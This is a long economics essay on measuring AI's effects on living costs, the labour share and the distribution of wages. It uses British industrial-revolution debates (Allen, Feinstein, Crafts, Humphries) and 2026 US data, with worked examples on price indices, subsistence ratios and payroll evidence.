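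In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen reviewed the sources behind Feinstein's and Clark's price indices. He judged that some of Clark's changes were improvements but that many others made the index worse. He then built a new index from what he considered the best components of each. The new index was much closer to Feinstein's, as was the real wage growth calculated with it.

This is better evidence than a simple endorsement, because an index built from both sets of components could have landed anywhere between them. It still depends on Allen's judgement about which components were best, and Clark was still defending his bread prices in 2018. People who build a price index for the age of AI could use Allen's procedure, swapping one disputed component at a time and publishing how far each swap moves the result. Readers would then know whether a reported gain depends on a single assumption,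 such as one about rent.

### Cheap AI and expensive necessities

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 92%. Housing, land and electricity may not get cheaper in the same way. AI might help design a block of flats, but it can't create more land near a city centre, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

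Gas lighting raised a similar problem for historians. To compare gas with candles, Clark used an 1832 estimate that 19 cubic feet of gas gave as much light as a pound of tallow candles. By the 1850s, that much gas cost about a sixth as much as the candles. But one historian of the industry argued that before 1870 only middle- and upper-class homes had gas, which would make its price irrelevant to most workers. Clark answered that the poor also benefited from gaslight in streets, pubs and shops. He gave gas a tenth of the weight for lighting between 1815 and 1849, and lighting was 4% of the basket, so a large fall in the price of gas had little effect on the whole index.

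The same caution applies to AI. A benchmark score, like the pound of candles, allows a comparison between an old system and a new one, but it isn't what people buy. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters gains little when it can solve harder physics problems, and may go on paying the same subscription. In that case, a 92% drop in the cost of a fixed level of performance saves the household nothing.

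Ordinary price statistics can also err in the opposite direction, by missing real benefits from AI. A free chatbot has no weight in an index based on household spending. If it replaces a paid translator, the household saves money, but the index may not record any fall in prices. If a subscription stays at $20 while the service improves, its price also counts as unchanged unless statisticians adjust for quality. But an index that adjusted fully for benchmark performance could show a fall in the cost of living that tenants would not recognise in their own expenses.

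The practical answer is to publish results with and without the quality adjustment, and to show necessities separately in both. Quality can also get worse. Feinstein noted that British workers' food and drink became increasingly adulterated. Counting this hidden price rise would have made his results even gloomier. Patients also face a hidden price rise if a clinic replaces a doctor's appointment with a worse automated service at the same fee.

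American prices since the pandemic show how far the cost of necessities can diverge from the rest of the economy. Morris (2026), in *Here’s a model of consumer sentiment that doesn’t suck*, reports that rent has risen by about 30% in five years and that the price of essentials is roughly 10 to 15% above its pre-pandemic trend. *The way we were*, a study from Stanford's economic policy institute, compared prices and wages with their own earlier trends. Wages rose above trend after the pandemic, but by less than the prices of groceries, electricity and rent did. These increases followed a pandemic, so they are not evidence that AI has made necessities more expensive. They do affect the choice of baseline, because a series that starts in 2019 will already include a large rise in living costs that AI did not cause.

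Data centres could raise or lower household electricity bills. If a utility builds new lines and power stations for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, a family's bill can rise even though the family uses no more power. If the data centre pays more than the extra cost of serving it, the surplus can help pay for the existing network and lower other customers' bills. National averages would blur both effects, so a monitor should track the cost of a fixed amount of household electricity in places where data centres are expanding and compare it with the cost in similar places where they are not. It should account separately for fuel costs, storms and changes in regulation, which could also affect bills during the same period.

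Local prices also matter when comparing wages. Humphries and Weisdorf cite Clark's finding that money wages were as much as 25% higher in English towns than in the countryside, but that higher living costs, especially rent, cancelled most of the advantage. A region with many data centres could likewise have high wages but rents that leave tenants no better off.

### Whose spending sets the weights

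Living costs can rise for one household and fall for another even when both pay the same prices. Suppose that the price of necessities rises by 30%, the price of AI services falls by 90% and nothing else changes. A cashier's household spends 50% of its money on necessities and 10% on AI services. A consultant's household spends 25% on necessities and 30% on AI services, which is far more than an ordinary household spends on AI now.

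| | Cashier's household | Consultant's household |
|---|---|---|
| Necessities | 50% × 30% = +15 points | 25% × 30% = +7.5 points |
| AI services | 10% × −90% = −9 points | 30% × −90% = −27 points |
| Everything else | 40% × 0 = 0 | 45% × 0 = 0 |
| Change in prices | +6% | −19.5% |

These figures use first-year weights, as a Laspeyres index does. A geometric index with the same weights would show prices falling by about 9% for the cashier and about 46% for the consultant. The choice of formula alone turns the cashier's loss into a gain, even though her necessities cost 30% more either way.

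National indices usually weight households by how much they spend. This makes sense for adjusting the nation's total spending for inflation, because a household that spends five times as much accounts for five times as much of the total, but it describes a typical household badly. In a town with nine households like the cashier's, each spending $30,000 a year, and one like the consultant's, spending $150,000, the consultant's household would account for 36% of all spending. The town's index would fall by 3.1%, even though nine of the ten households face higher prices. If every household counted equally, average inflation would be 3.5%.

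Economists sometimes call a price index "plutocratic" if it weights households by their spending and "democratic" if it counts them equally. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses the democratic method for its Household Costs Indices. But even a democratic average can hide one group's losses. If half of all households gain 10% from cheaper AI and the other half lose 10% to higher rents, the average does not change, so a monitor also needs separate indices for different income groups.

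Inflation already differed between income groups before AI. Jaravel (2017), in *Unequal gains from product innovations*, argues that richer American households tend to face lower inflation because companies develop more products for them as their spending grows, and competition between these products holds prices down. Jaravel found support for this prediction in data on the whole range of consumer spending going back to 1953. AI could widen the inflation gap if companies concentrate on services for richer households while poorer households continue to spend most of their money on rent and food.

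AI could also narrow the gap between rich and poor households. A cheap and reliable AI tutor or legal adviser might be worth more to a poor family that could never have hired a person than to a rich one. An index based on last year's spending would miss most of this benefit, because the poor family was spending nothing on tutors or lawyers. Group indices should therefore be used with direct evidence of what people have started to use and whether it has replaced something they needed. Otherwise a monitor might mistake a real improvement for a loss because it did not involve a purchase.

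Separate indices also require the prices that each group of households pays. In London in 1827, according to Clark, the Bethlem asylum paid 13 pence for a gallon of milk, the Clothworkers' Guild paid 20 and the King's household paid 24. The buyers probably did not all get the same milk, but a poor household today may pay more for the same electricity because it uses a prepayment meter, or more per kilogram for rice because it can afford only a small bag. An index that combines poor households' spending shares with average prices would leave out these differences.

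### A basket of basic needs

The best test of absolute disempowerment is whether people can afford a fixed basket of necessities. Allen developed such baskets to compare workers' living standards across countries and centuries. Humphries and Weisdorf describe his "respectability" basket, which provides an adult with 2,500 calories a day, plus linen for clothing, candles, lamp oil, fuel and an allowance for rent. Allen later proposed a "bare bones" basket, which represents survival at the lowest cost.

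Dividing income by the cost of such a basket gives a ratio that is easy to interpret:

subsistence ratio = household income after tax ÷ cost of the household's basic basket

At a ratio of 2, the household could pay for its basic needs twice. If the ratio is below 1, the household must go without something, borrow, or rely on help not counted in its income.

A pensioner in the same imaginary town has an income of $18,000 and basic needs that cost $15,000, so her ratio is 1.2. The price of the basket then rises by 30%, to $19,500, while her pension rises by 5%, to $18,900. Her ratio falls to 0.97, and she can no longer afford everything in the basket. A statistician who adjusted her pension using the town's ordinary price index would find that her real income had risen by about 8%.

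The ratio works here because low AI prices cannot offset high rents. Most price indices average all of a household's spending, which suits a broad measure of living standards but not a test of whether households can afford basic needs. Using the basket also avoids having to estimate how much better this year's chatbot is than last year's, which is one of the most contestable numbers in the exercise.

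The most serious objection to a basic-needs basket concerns what belongs in it. Allen's basket includes lamp oil but no telephone, and a modern version limited to food, shelter and fuel would miss people who cannot apply for a job because they have no internet connection. But a basket that added every new comfort would eventually stop measuring basic needs. One workable rule is to add an item when people can't get work, medical care or public services without it, and to price the cheapest adequate version. Access to an AI system might qualify one day. If it remained cheap, adding it would hardly change the cost of the basket.

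A poor household may also have needs that an average basket omits, such as insulin or transport from a remote village. Monitors should therefore price several versions of the basket, for different places and types of household, and report how many people fall below 1 in each, because the average ratio could be 3 even if a tenth of the population were below 1. The group indices are a better guide than the basket for households well above that level, whose welfare could fall a long way before their basic needs were at risk.

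When the ratio falls, the cost of each item helps show why. If food prices are stable while rent and electricity climb, AI businesses may be outbidding households for land and energy. A housing shortage caused by planning laws could also fit this pattern, so a monitor would still have to find out who is buying the land and power.

When market rents jump, the average rent people pay rises only gradually, because most tenants are part-way through a lease. Pricing one version of the basket at the rents charged to new tenants would reveal the increase earlier. It would also reflect the rent faced by anyone who has lost a job and must move to find another.

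## Comparing pay with output

Suppose a worker produces 40% more than she did ten years ago, but her pay buys only 10% more. Her employer may have kept most of the gain, or the price of what she makes may have fallen so much that her employer has hardly any more money to pay her with than before.

Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for the decades when British wages lagged behind output. Historians have argued over this gap, and much of the argument is about which prices to use when adjusting wages for inflation.

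### Allen's explanation of the pause

According to figures Allen cited, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while Feinstein's index of real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. While wages lagged, the profit rate (profits as a percentage of the capital stock) roughly doubled, from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth.

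Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. The new machines let each worker produce more, but only after someone had paid for mills, canals and houses in the growing towns. Employers could not easily replace capital with more workers. Allen put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, employers use only about 2% more capital per worker.

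Capital was scarce, so its owners earned more from it, and profits grew as a share of national income. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from profits and rents. In the model, capitalists save about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. Rising profits therefore paid for more investment, which rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to keep pace with output.

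Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduces the timing of the pause between those dates, which counts in its favour. When he reran it without population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, since it continued after 1860 while wages rose.

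The profit figures are less reliable than the wage figures. Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages and rent from GDP, so any error in the wage total produces an opposite error in profits, which carries over into the model. Business records give his profit figures some support, showing that cotton firms earned 9–13% on their capital around 1800 and woollen firms earned 12–16% in the 1850s.

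The eventual recovery of wages in this account depends on capital needing workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the equivalent condition for AI. In its model, more AI capital raises the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. For a range of values above 1, more AI capital raises real wages but lowers the labour share. The same kind of investment that eventually helped British workers catch up would then reduce labour's share further.

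### Crafts's revision

Crafts went back to the pause in a paper that he circulated in 2020 and published in 2022. He had newer annual estimates of British GDP and its prices, and they show output per worker rising by 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. He also changed the prices used to work out labour's share of national income, for a reason that follows from the definition of that share:

labour share = total pay ÷ GDP in current prices = (w × L) ÷ (p × Y)

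Here w is average money pay, L is the number of workers, p is the GDP deflator (the price index of everything a country produces) and Y is real GDP. The same expression can be rearranged:

labour share = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

The first term, w ÷ p, is the *product wage*, or money pay divided by the GDP deflator. The second is output per worker. The formula does not include the prices workers pay for things like bread and rent. Allen did not have annual output prices, so he used the *consumption wage*, which is money pay divided by the prices workers pay. The consumption wage is the right measure of living standards, but comparing pay with output requires the product wage.

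The formula gives the share in any year if the share in one other year is known. Crafts started from 55.8% in 1800. By 1840 the product wage had risen by 34.2% and output per worker by 26.5%, so the share was 55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or 59.2%.

Allen's and Crafts's estimates both start at 55.8% and use the same money wages, but by 1860 Allen's fall to 44.4% while Crafts's rise to 60.2%. Crafts's own figures for wages and output can be used to check whether the change of price index explains the whole difference.

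| How the 1860 labour share is calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| Allen's estimate | 44.4% |
| Consumption wage, with the newer output figures | 54.8% |
| Product wage, with the newer output figures | 62.1% |

The last line should match Crafts's 60.2% but is slightly off, though his 1840 figure can be reproduced exactly. Changing the price index adds about seven points, and slower growth in output explains much of the other ten. Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose by about 69% between 1800 and 1860, compared with 44% in the newer figures. Citing Crafts as proof that the pause was merely a mistake about prices therefore overstates the case.

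Prices mattered because Britain exported so much of what its factories made. The price of its exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. Cheap cotton lowered the GDP deflator, but cotton made up less than 1% of the basket Clark used to measure living costs.

Suppose a weaver learns to produce twice as much cloth and the price of cloth halves. Real output per worker has doubled, but her employer takes in the same money. If he pays her the same wage and the price of bread hasn't changed, she can buy only as much bread as before. The gain goes to the cloth's buyers, who may live in another country, and labour's share of the mill's income stays the same.

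Allen had anticipated this objection. He also calculated the labour share in current prices, which requires no deflator, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. That check is weakest in its estimate of property income in 1801, which comes from tax returns. Clark argued that tax evasion had hidden more of this income than earlier historians had assumed. If he is right, the labour share was below 50% in 1801 and fell by less. Allen replied that Clark had inferred the missing income from rents on new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising.

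Most of the other estimates that Crafts collected suggest that labour's share was stable, although Clark's rises from 57.7% in 1800 to 65.1% in 1860. Allen's own later estimate, published in 2019, is more telling. It puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, based on social tables, which are lists from the time showing the number and income of families in each class. A large fall in the first half of the century now looks unlikely.

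Crafts estimates that profits still rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share dropped from 21.8% to 8.5%. He thinks workers gained so little in the early decades mainly because there was little growth to share. In 1820, output per worker was only 15.9% higher than in 1770, and the consumption wage was 11.6% higher. Steam power contributed almost nothing to productivity before 1830 and had its greatest effect nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

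### Why both deflators are needed

The two wage measures can be combined to show why pay has fallen behind output:

consumption wage ÷ output per worker = labour share × (output prices ÷ living costs)

If the left-hand side falls, workers' purchasing power is lagging behind what they produce. The first term on the right shows how much of that comes from distribution, and the second how much comes from relative prices. Applied to Crafts's figures, the formula gives this result:

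| Britain | 1770–1800 | 1800–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +13.8% | +26.5% |
| Consumption wage | +9.3% | +16.3% |
| Consumption wage relative to output | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| Effect of distribution | −8.4% | +6.1% |
| Effect of relative prices | +4.9% | −13.3% |

The two effects multiply, so they do not add up exactly. Workers fell behind in both periods. Before 1800 their share of national income shrank, although prices moved in their favour. After 1800 their share grew, but the price of what they bought rose relative to the price of what they made.

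The remedies also differ. Stronger unions or a tax on profits might help when distribution is the cause, but they would do less about high food prices, which the Corn Laws helped sustain until 1846 by restricting grain imports to Britain.

AI could reproduce the second British pattern. If a country exported large amounts of AI services and their price fell steeply every year, its GDP deflator would fall relative to rent and groceries. The product wage would look strong and the labour share might hold steady, even though a bus driver's pay bought no more than before. An analyst using only the GDP deflator would miss this stagnation, while one using only consumer prices might accuse employers of keeping money they never received.

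### What the American figures show now

Statisticians can now add up pay and income directly, so they do not need to infer the labour share from wages and prices. For American businesses outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the share for the second quarter of 2026 to 52.8%, from a first estimate of 52.9% (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Small movements can therefore come from revisions. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

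That is a loss of 11 points in 26 years, or about 0.4 points a year. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts earlier declines around the world at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, including a fall of about five points in the global corporate labour share between 1975 and 2012.

A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is also at a low. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and firms earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP. On present trends, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which the share is below half. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

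The US third-quarter data also allow a rough version of the British calculation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, which implies that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives growth of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, so output prices rose by about 1.8%. The prices households pay rose by 2.1%.

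The consumption wage therefore grew by about 0.8% and the product wage by about 1.0%, both far less than output per hour. Nearly all of the gap came from distribution, unlike in Britain after 1800. If business prices rose as fast as prices in the whole economy, the official labour share fell by about another 0.3 percentage points, to about 52.5%. These figures cover only one quarter, and the productivity figure predates a large upward revision to GDP, so the calculation is more useful for illustrating the method than as evidence of a trend.

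### What can distort the labour share

A self-employed shop owner earns a single income, part of it pay for her work and part a return on the shop, and someone has to decide how to divide it. Allen raised manual workers' average earnings by 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people, and assumed that this mark-up never changed. The official American series uses employees' hourly pay for the self-employed, while the 49.6% figure covers only employees.

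AI may make it harder to separate labour income from capital income. Suppose a consultant uses AI agents in place of a staff of ten and earns $800,000 for 2,000 hours of work. If statisticians credit her with a wage of $50 an hour, they record $100,000 as labour income and $700,000 as capital income. Some of that $700,000 surely pays for her own skill, but statisticians could not tell how much from her accounts.

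AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. American statistics generally count these as pay when employees receive them or exercise their options, at the value on that day. If an engineer's grant was worth $300,000 when she was hired and $1.2 million when she received the shares, the accounts record $1.2 million of pay in that year. A stock-market boom can therefore keep the labour share higher by raising the recorded pay of a few thousand very well-paid people. Any later gain is a capital gain and does not enter GDP, although it may add far more to her wealth than her salary does.

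GDP includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. The capital stock in Allen's model lost 2.4% of its value a year, whereas a server with a working life of five years loses about 20%. As servers make up more of the capital stock, a larger share of capital's income pays for replacements. In the example below, labour's share of GDP falls by nearly four percentage points, but its share of income after depreciation hardly changes.

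| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 110 |
| Pay | 60 | 62 |
| Depreciation | 15 | 22 |
| Pay as a share of GDP | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| Pay as a share of GDP minus depreciation | 70.6% | 70.5% |

The second share better shows whether owners are gaining at workers' expense. The first still matters for disempowerment because it shows how much of the economy's output goes into keeping machines running. A monitor should publish both, along with the assumed lifetime of a chip, since changing it from five years to three would alter the result.

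Companies can distort the labour share by booking profits abroad. If a company develops an AI model in California and assigns the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, some of the profit appears in that country's GDP. This makes the labour share look too high in the United States and too low in the other country. Ireland's statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income partly because of distortions like this.

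When companies replace workers with AI bought from abroad, the fall in the labour share also understates how much income workers have lost. If a British firm cuts £50 million from its payroll and pays an American supplier £20 million for an AI system, British pay falls by £50 million, British profits rise by £30 million, and the remaining £20 million leaves British GDP. The labour share falls by less than it would if GDP had stayed the same.

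### Whether AI caused the fall

The long decline since 1960 mostly predates capable AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes it first to globalisation and automation, and later to "superstar" firms, which make large sales with relatively few workers.

The recent fall is harder to judge. The official share dropped by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, as much as in the earlier worldwide declines, which took five to nine years. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the same quarter, on the revised figures. But quarterly profits often swing widely, and the AI boom did not necessarily cause the jump that coincided with it.

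Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors. But AI can lower the labour share even without putting anyone out of work. As companies rush to buy chips and rent data centres, income shifts towards the firms that supply them, which have high profits and small payrolls.

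A fall in the labour share caused by a building boom might reverse when the boom ends, but a fall caused by replacing workers probably would not. To tell them apart, a monitor could split the change in the national labour share into the change within each industry and the change due to the growth of industries that always had a low labour share. If AI is replacing people, the share should fall within insurance, accounting and other industries that use AI heavily, and it should fall more in firms that adopted AI early than in similar firms that did not.

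On present evidence, AI cannot explain most of the 11 points lost since 2000. It could well explain part of the 2026 drop, but the national figure alone cannot show how much.

### An AI share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of human labour and capital. This would be useful because the labour share can show that income has moved away from workers, but not whether it went to AI, landlords or a drug company with a valuable patent.

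It is difficult to decide what to count as AI's share of output. Suppose an insurer employs ten clerks at $60,000 each and replaces them with an AI system that costs $60,000 a year. The insurer now spends $60,000 on AI for work that used to cost $600,000. The $540,000 saved becomes profit for the insurer or lower premiums for its customers, and the accounts don't record it as a result of AI. If the system's price falls to $10,000 the next year, an AI share based on spending falls by five-sixths, although the AI does the same work.

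Adding the full $600,000 to the incomes that make up GDP would count some money twice, because nobody receives that sum any more. The figure also depends on a guess about what people would be paid for work they no longer do, and after ten years without insurance clerks, there would be no wage to base that guess on.

A workable version would split capital's part of GDP in two:

GDP = labour income + income from AI capital + income from other capital

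AI capital would include chips, data centres and the models themselves. An AI company's payments to its engineers would still count as labour, and the electricity it buys would count as the power company's output. The three shares would add up to 100%. Statisticians could also publish a separate estimate, outside GDP, of how much work AI does, measured in the hours people would need to do it.

Cloud companies and AI developers hold most of the necessary data, such as revenue by industry and country. They regard much of it as a commercial secret, so a statistics office would probably need a legal power to collect it and a duty to publish only totals. The office would also have to survey firms that use AI, because a bank that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers pays no AI supplier. Those servers may also process ordinary payments, and any division of their cost between the two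 uses would be partly arbitrary. It would also be partly arbitrary to decide how much of the revenue from a word processor or search engine with AI built in counts as AI revenue, since many customers would have bought the product anyway.

Even a good estimate would be easy to misread. Income from AI capital goes to shareholders, lenders and founders, not to AI systems, so the meaning of a 10% AI share would depend on whether pension funds or a few families owned most of the stock. National figures would also omit AI rented from abroad, unless statisticians recorded those imports separately, and would omit free chatbots almost entirely.

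Measuring income from AI capital would still help explain a fall in the labour share. If the labour share fell by five points while that income stayed at 1% of GDP, a monitor would have good reason to check housing, monopolies or the higher returns that investors demand for taking risks before blaming AI suppliers. Very cheap AI could still be replacing workers, so the monitor also needs the estimate of work done by AI. If both AI figures rose sharply in the same industries where the labour share was falling, the evidence that AI was responsible would be much stronger.

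The measure cannot capture control over other people's money. Suppose a retailer pays $2 million a year for an AI system that chooses its suppliers and sets the terms for $500 million of purchases. The accounts would record the AI's contribution as at most $2 million, even though its decisions affect the full $500 million and can lose suppliers their contracts.

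## Deciding whose income is counted

Labour's share of national income combines the pay of all workers, so it could hold steady while insurance clerks lost half their pay and electricians gained the same amount. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI hardly changes workers' total income but reduces cognitive workers' income by nearly a third. An average wage can hide the same kind of shift, and it also depends on easily overlooked choices, such as whether to average over days or years and whether to include people without jobs.

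### Day wages and yearly incomes

Most British wage records give the rate for a day's work, but a family has to live on a year's income. Historians usually got from one to the other by assuming 250 working days, roughly a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Humphries and Weisdorf think this suits the present better than the past. They compared the pay of men hired by the year with the pay of men hired by the day, and worked out how many days a labourer needed to earn the same amount:

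implied working year = yearly pay ÷ day wage

If a farm servant's money and board came to £20 a year, or 4,800 pence, and a labourer earned 16 pence a day, the labourer would have to work 300 days to earn as much. In historical records, the working year implied by this comparison lengthens from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution.

Hans-Joachim Voth reached a similar result from court records, in which witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of a crime. Humphries and Weisdorf report that his estimates for the industrial revolution run as high as 330 working days a year. A labourer who worked that much earned 32% more a year than the 250-day assumption implies.

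A longer working year makes workers look richer. If a day's wage buys no more than before and the working year lengthens from 250 days to 300, yearly income rises by 20% and the worker loses fifty days of rest. De Vries argued that people chose to work more because there were new things to buy. They may also have had more children to feed, fewer ways to live without a wage, or less power to refuse. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open why people worked more, and income figures can't show the reason.

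Working more days per year also accounts for part of Engels' pause. GDP includes what people produce on the extra days, but a wage series that assumes 250 days of work a year leaves out the pay for them. The two therefore diverge even if employers pay for every hour. The yearly incomes follow GDP per person more closely than the older series does, although labour's share still reaches its lowest point in the early industrial period.

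A weakness of the method is that it gives the number of days a labourer needed to work, whether or not he could find that much work. A man who looked for 300 days' work and found 200 earned less. When Humphries and Weisdorf allowed for day labourers earning 5% more in a year than men on annual contracts in this period, the trend hardly changed. They did not test the opposite case, in which day labourers earned less because they spent months without work. By 1871 only about 16% of hired farm workers were on annual contracts, so the yearly series may describe the steadier jobs.

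### One man's wage and a family's needs

Both kinds of record mostly concern men, and a man's wage can be a poor guide to how his family lived. Humphries (2011), in *The Lure of Aggregates and the Pitfalls of the Patriarchal Perspective*, illustrates this with the household of a gardener in Ealing, near London, whose budget Sir Frederic Eden recorded in the 1790s. Allen had used the same household to show how well British workers lived, putting the gardener's pay at 15 shillings a week, enough for meat, tea, sugar and schooling.

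Humphries went back to Eden's account. The gardener's regular wage was 11 shillings a week, and in summer he worked from six to six. He also earned money from piecework and jobs for other people after hours, and his wife earned about £1 at the hay harvest. The regular wage made up only 74% of the family's yearly income of £38 12s, and they spent £39 0s 4d. The children wore clothes cut down from their father's. His employer let him take vegetables and skimmed milk, and he was asking for a rise.

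The gardener also had four children. Allen had assumed that a family needs about three times as much as one man, but by modern United Nations nutrition standards this family needed nearly four times as much. It needed between 10,237 and 10,787 calories a day, while three times the gardener's own requirement is between 7,950 and 8,850. People in the 1790s were smaller than the standards assume, but that affects the man's figure as well as his family's, so it should have little effect on the ratio.

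Allen's multiple works for a couple with two small children, but it becomes too low as the children grow or more are born. Breastfeeding alone requires about 675 extra calories a day during a baby's first six months. A couple could live comfortably on a wage at twenty-five and go hungry on the same wage at thirty-five, with no change in any index of real wages.

Even the size of a typical family depends on whom one averages over. Married women who lived to 50 in the early nineteenth century had 5.5 children on average, but the average child belonged to a family of 7.6. A family of ten contains ten children who can each report having nine siblings, and a childless couple contains none. If half of all women have four children and half have none, the average woman has two, yet every child grows up in a family of four. In general:

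average family size for children = mean + (variance ÷ mean)

The mean and variance here describe the number of children per woman. Humphries's figures give 5.54 + 11.26 ÷ 5.54, or 7.57. A modern statistic that counts each household once has the same defect. If large families are poorer, the share of children in poverty will be higher than the share of households in poverty.

Many children had no father's wage to live on. Simulations based on English death rates suggest that 14–15% of children lost their fathers before age 14 between 1800 and 1837. Humphries estimated from working men's autobiographies that 8–18% of the men had grown up apart from a father who was still alive. Some of these fathers had joined the army or left to look for work, and others had abandoned their families. Families without a father lived on what women and children could earn, with help from relatives, charity and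 poor relief.

Employers took an interest in such families. John Wyatt, who helped develop an early spinning machine, calculated that a clothier with a hundred workers could dismiss thirty of the best, take on ten children or disabled people, and be 35% richer. Richard Arkwright chose Cromford in Derbyshire for his water-powered mill because he hoped to hire the children of lead miners whose mines were running out. The miners refused to send them, so he recruited elsewhere, and the youngest of his first 200 workers was seven.

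Counting the whole family's income would include these earnings, but it can also mislead. Suppose a father's pay falls from 12 shillings a week to 10, and he sends two children to the mill for 2 shillings each. The family's income has risen by 17%, but a monitor would need the hours each member worked to see how much extra work the family did for it. Household income also doesn't show how the family shares it. Humphries argues that many families protected the father's food so that he could keep working, while his wife and children ate less when food was short.

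Feinstein tried to use wages to estimate families' standard of living across the whole country. He took the average earnings of manual workers, men and women, and adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the extra costs of town life. On this basis, the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Adjustments that look small can offset most of a pay rise. If real pay rises by 20%, but unemployment goes from 4% to 8% and each worker supports 4.4 people instead of 4, income per person rises by less than 5% (1.20 × (0.92 ÷ 0.96) ÷ (4.4 ÷ 4) = 1.045).

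### Weavers inside a steady average

Handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, a fall of 59%. Even if prices had dropped by a quarter in that time, a weaver's pay would have bought 45% less. The weekly figures may also understate how far pay for the same work fell, because employers paid by the piece and weavers could make up some of the loss by working longer.

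An average wage can stay the same through a collapse like this. If weavers made up 5% of the workforce and started on average pay, their lost earnings would lower the average by about 3%, and a 3% rise for everyone else would cancel that. The median, the pay of the worker in the middle, would be even less useful, because weavers who started in the lower half could have fallen to the very bottom without changing it. Only a separate series for weavers, or for the lowest-paid tenth of workers, would have shown the collapse.

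It would not have revealed why the weavers' pay collapsed. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, when roughly 240,000 people still wove cotton by hand. Good pay had drawn many people into a trade that was easy to learn, and soldiers came home looking for work after 1815. Pay can collapse before a technology takes over most of an occupation, but in this case competition among the weavers themselves probably caused much of the early decline.

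### How job losses can raise average pay

The weavers stayed in the wage records, but people who lose their jobs altogether drop out of the average wage. If they were paid less than average, their leaving raises it. Suppose a town has a hundred workers, fifty earning 20 and fifty earning 40. Twenty of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs and everyone else takes a 2% pay cut. All hundred people are worse off and total pay falls from 3,000 to 2,548, but the average wage rises from 30 to 31.85 because it now covers only the eighty people still employed.

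| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay of people in work | 30 | 31.85 | +6% |
| Median pay of people in work | 30 | 39.20 | +31% |
| Average pay of the 80 who kept their jobs | 32.50 | 31.85 | −2% |
| Median pay of all 100, counting the jobless as zero | 30 | 29.40 | −2% |
| Average pay of all 100, counting the jobless as zero | 30 | 25.48 | −15% |

The median is the most misleading measure in this example, although statisticians often recommend it because a few very high earners cannot distort it. (When half the workers earn 20 and half earn 40, the median is by convention the midpoint, 30.) Following the same people removes the false increase, but the figure for those who kept their jobs leaves out most of the loss. Only the average over all hundred people includes all of it.

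In April 2020, American employers cut about 20 million jobs, many of them low-paid jobs in restaurants and hotels, and average hourly earnings rose by nearly 5%. Few people mistook the rise for prosperity, because the unemployment was widely reported. If similar job losses were spread over ten years and a few occupations, the rise in average earnings would be much easier to misread.

### Young workers on American payrolls

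The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting one group of workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much a language model could affect their tasks.

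Across all ages, they found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it rose by about 10%. The headline result combines the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

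Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment of young people fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the loss in exposed occupations.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper led with a figure of 13% for that month, based on comparing workers within the same firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recalculated the July figure when they switched measures, so the change in method does not explain the rise from 15% to 19%.

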